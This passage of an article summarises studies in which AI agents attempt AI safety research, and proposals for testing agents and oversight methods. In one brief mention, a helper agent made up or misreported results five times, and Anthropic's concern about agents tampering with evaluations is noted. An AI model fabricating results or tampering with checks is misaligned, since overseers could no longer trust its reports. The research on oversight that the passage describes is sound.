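A reviewer model had already pointed out many of the faults that the experts found, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer model would have recognised a good one.

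Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented their results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a helper agent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had been told to check, caught the error each time. The finished papers were weak but not very deceptive, at least to readers who had spent months on the same question. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion about detectors.

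GPT-5.6 Sol did little better on the question about tables. It found more realistic data, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest models, whose ability to do this kind of research the company had deliberately limited.

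Both questions were empirical, so the agents failed at a kind of research Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about. But he is mainly optimistic about evaluating such research, and the experts could evaluate it. They could tell that the papers were bad and explain why. The agents lacked the judgement to write better ones. The experiments with a score avoided much of this difficulty because people had already chosen the goal and how to measure it. None of the three asked agents to do conceptual work, such as writing an overall safety assessment.

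### What the researchers ask for

Bowkis and colleagues want ways to test agents and oversight methods on hard-to-check tasks with known answers. They suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research that the model hasn't seen. Researchers could then measure whether AI help brings non-experts closer to the experts' verdicts. To test how well agents combine evidence, they would ask them to predict sets of correlated events. They also propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another use AI help to find them.

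Their most unusual proposal is to have agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to account for. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so an error shared by all the old papers could carry over into the new ones.

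The teams that gave agents a score to optimise mostly ask for better measures. Anthropic wants evaluations that agents can't tamper with, and wants people to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if training rewards only results, and suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Faults that appear only after days of work would also slow the search, because each test would take so long.

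Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and stronger models, and want people with different expectations about AI to run such studies. Their method could also test conceptual research, since it needs only an unpublished paper and willing authors. Several experts would have to grade each answer because they often disagree. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about the answers to the big questions, so expert grades might still be useful.
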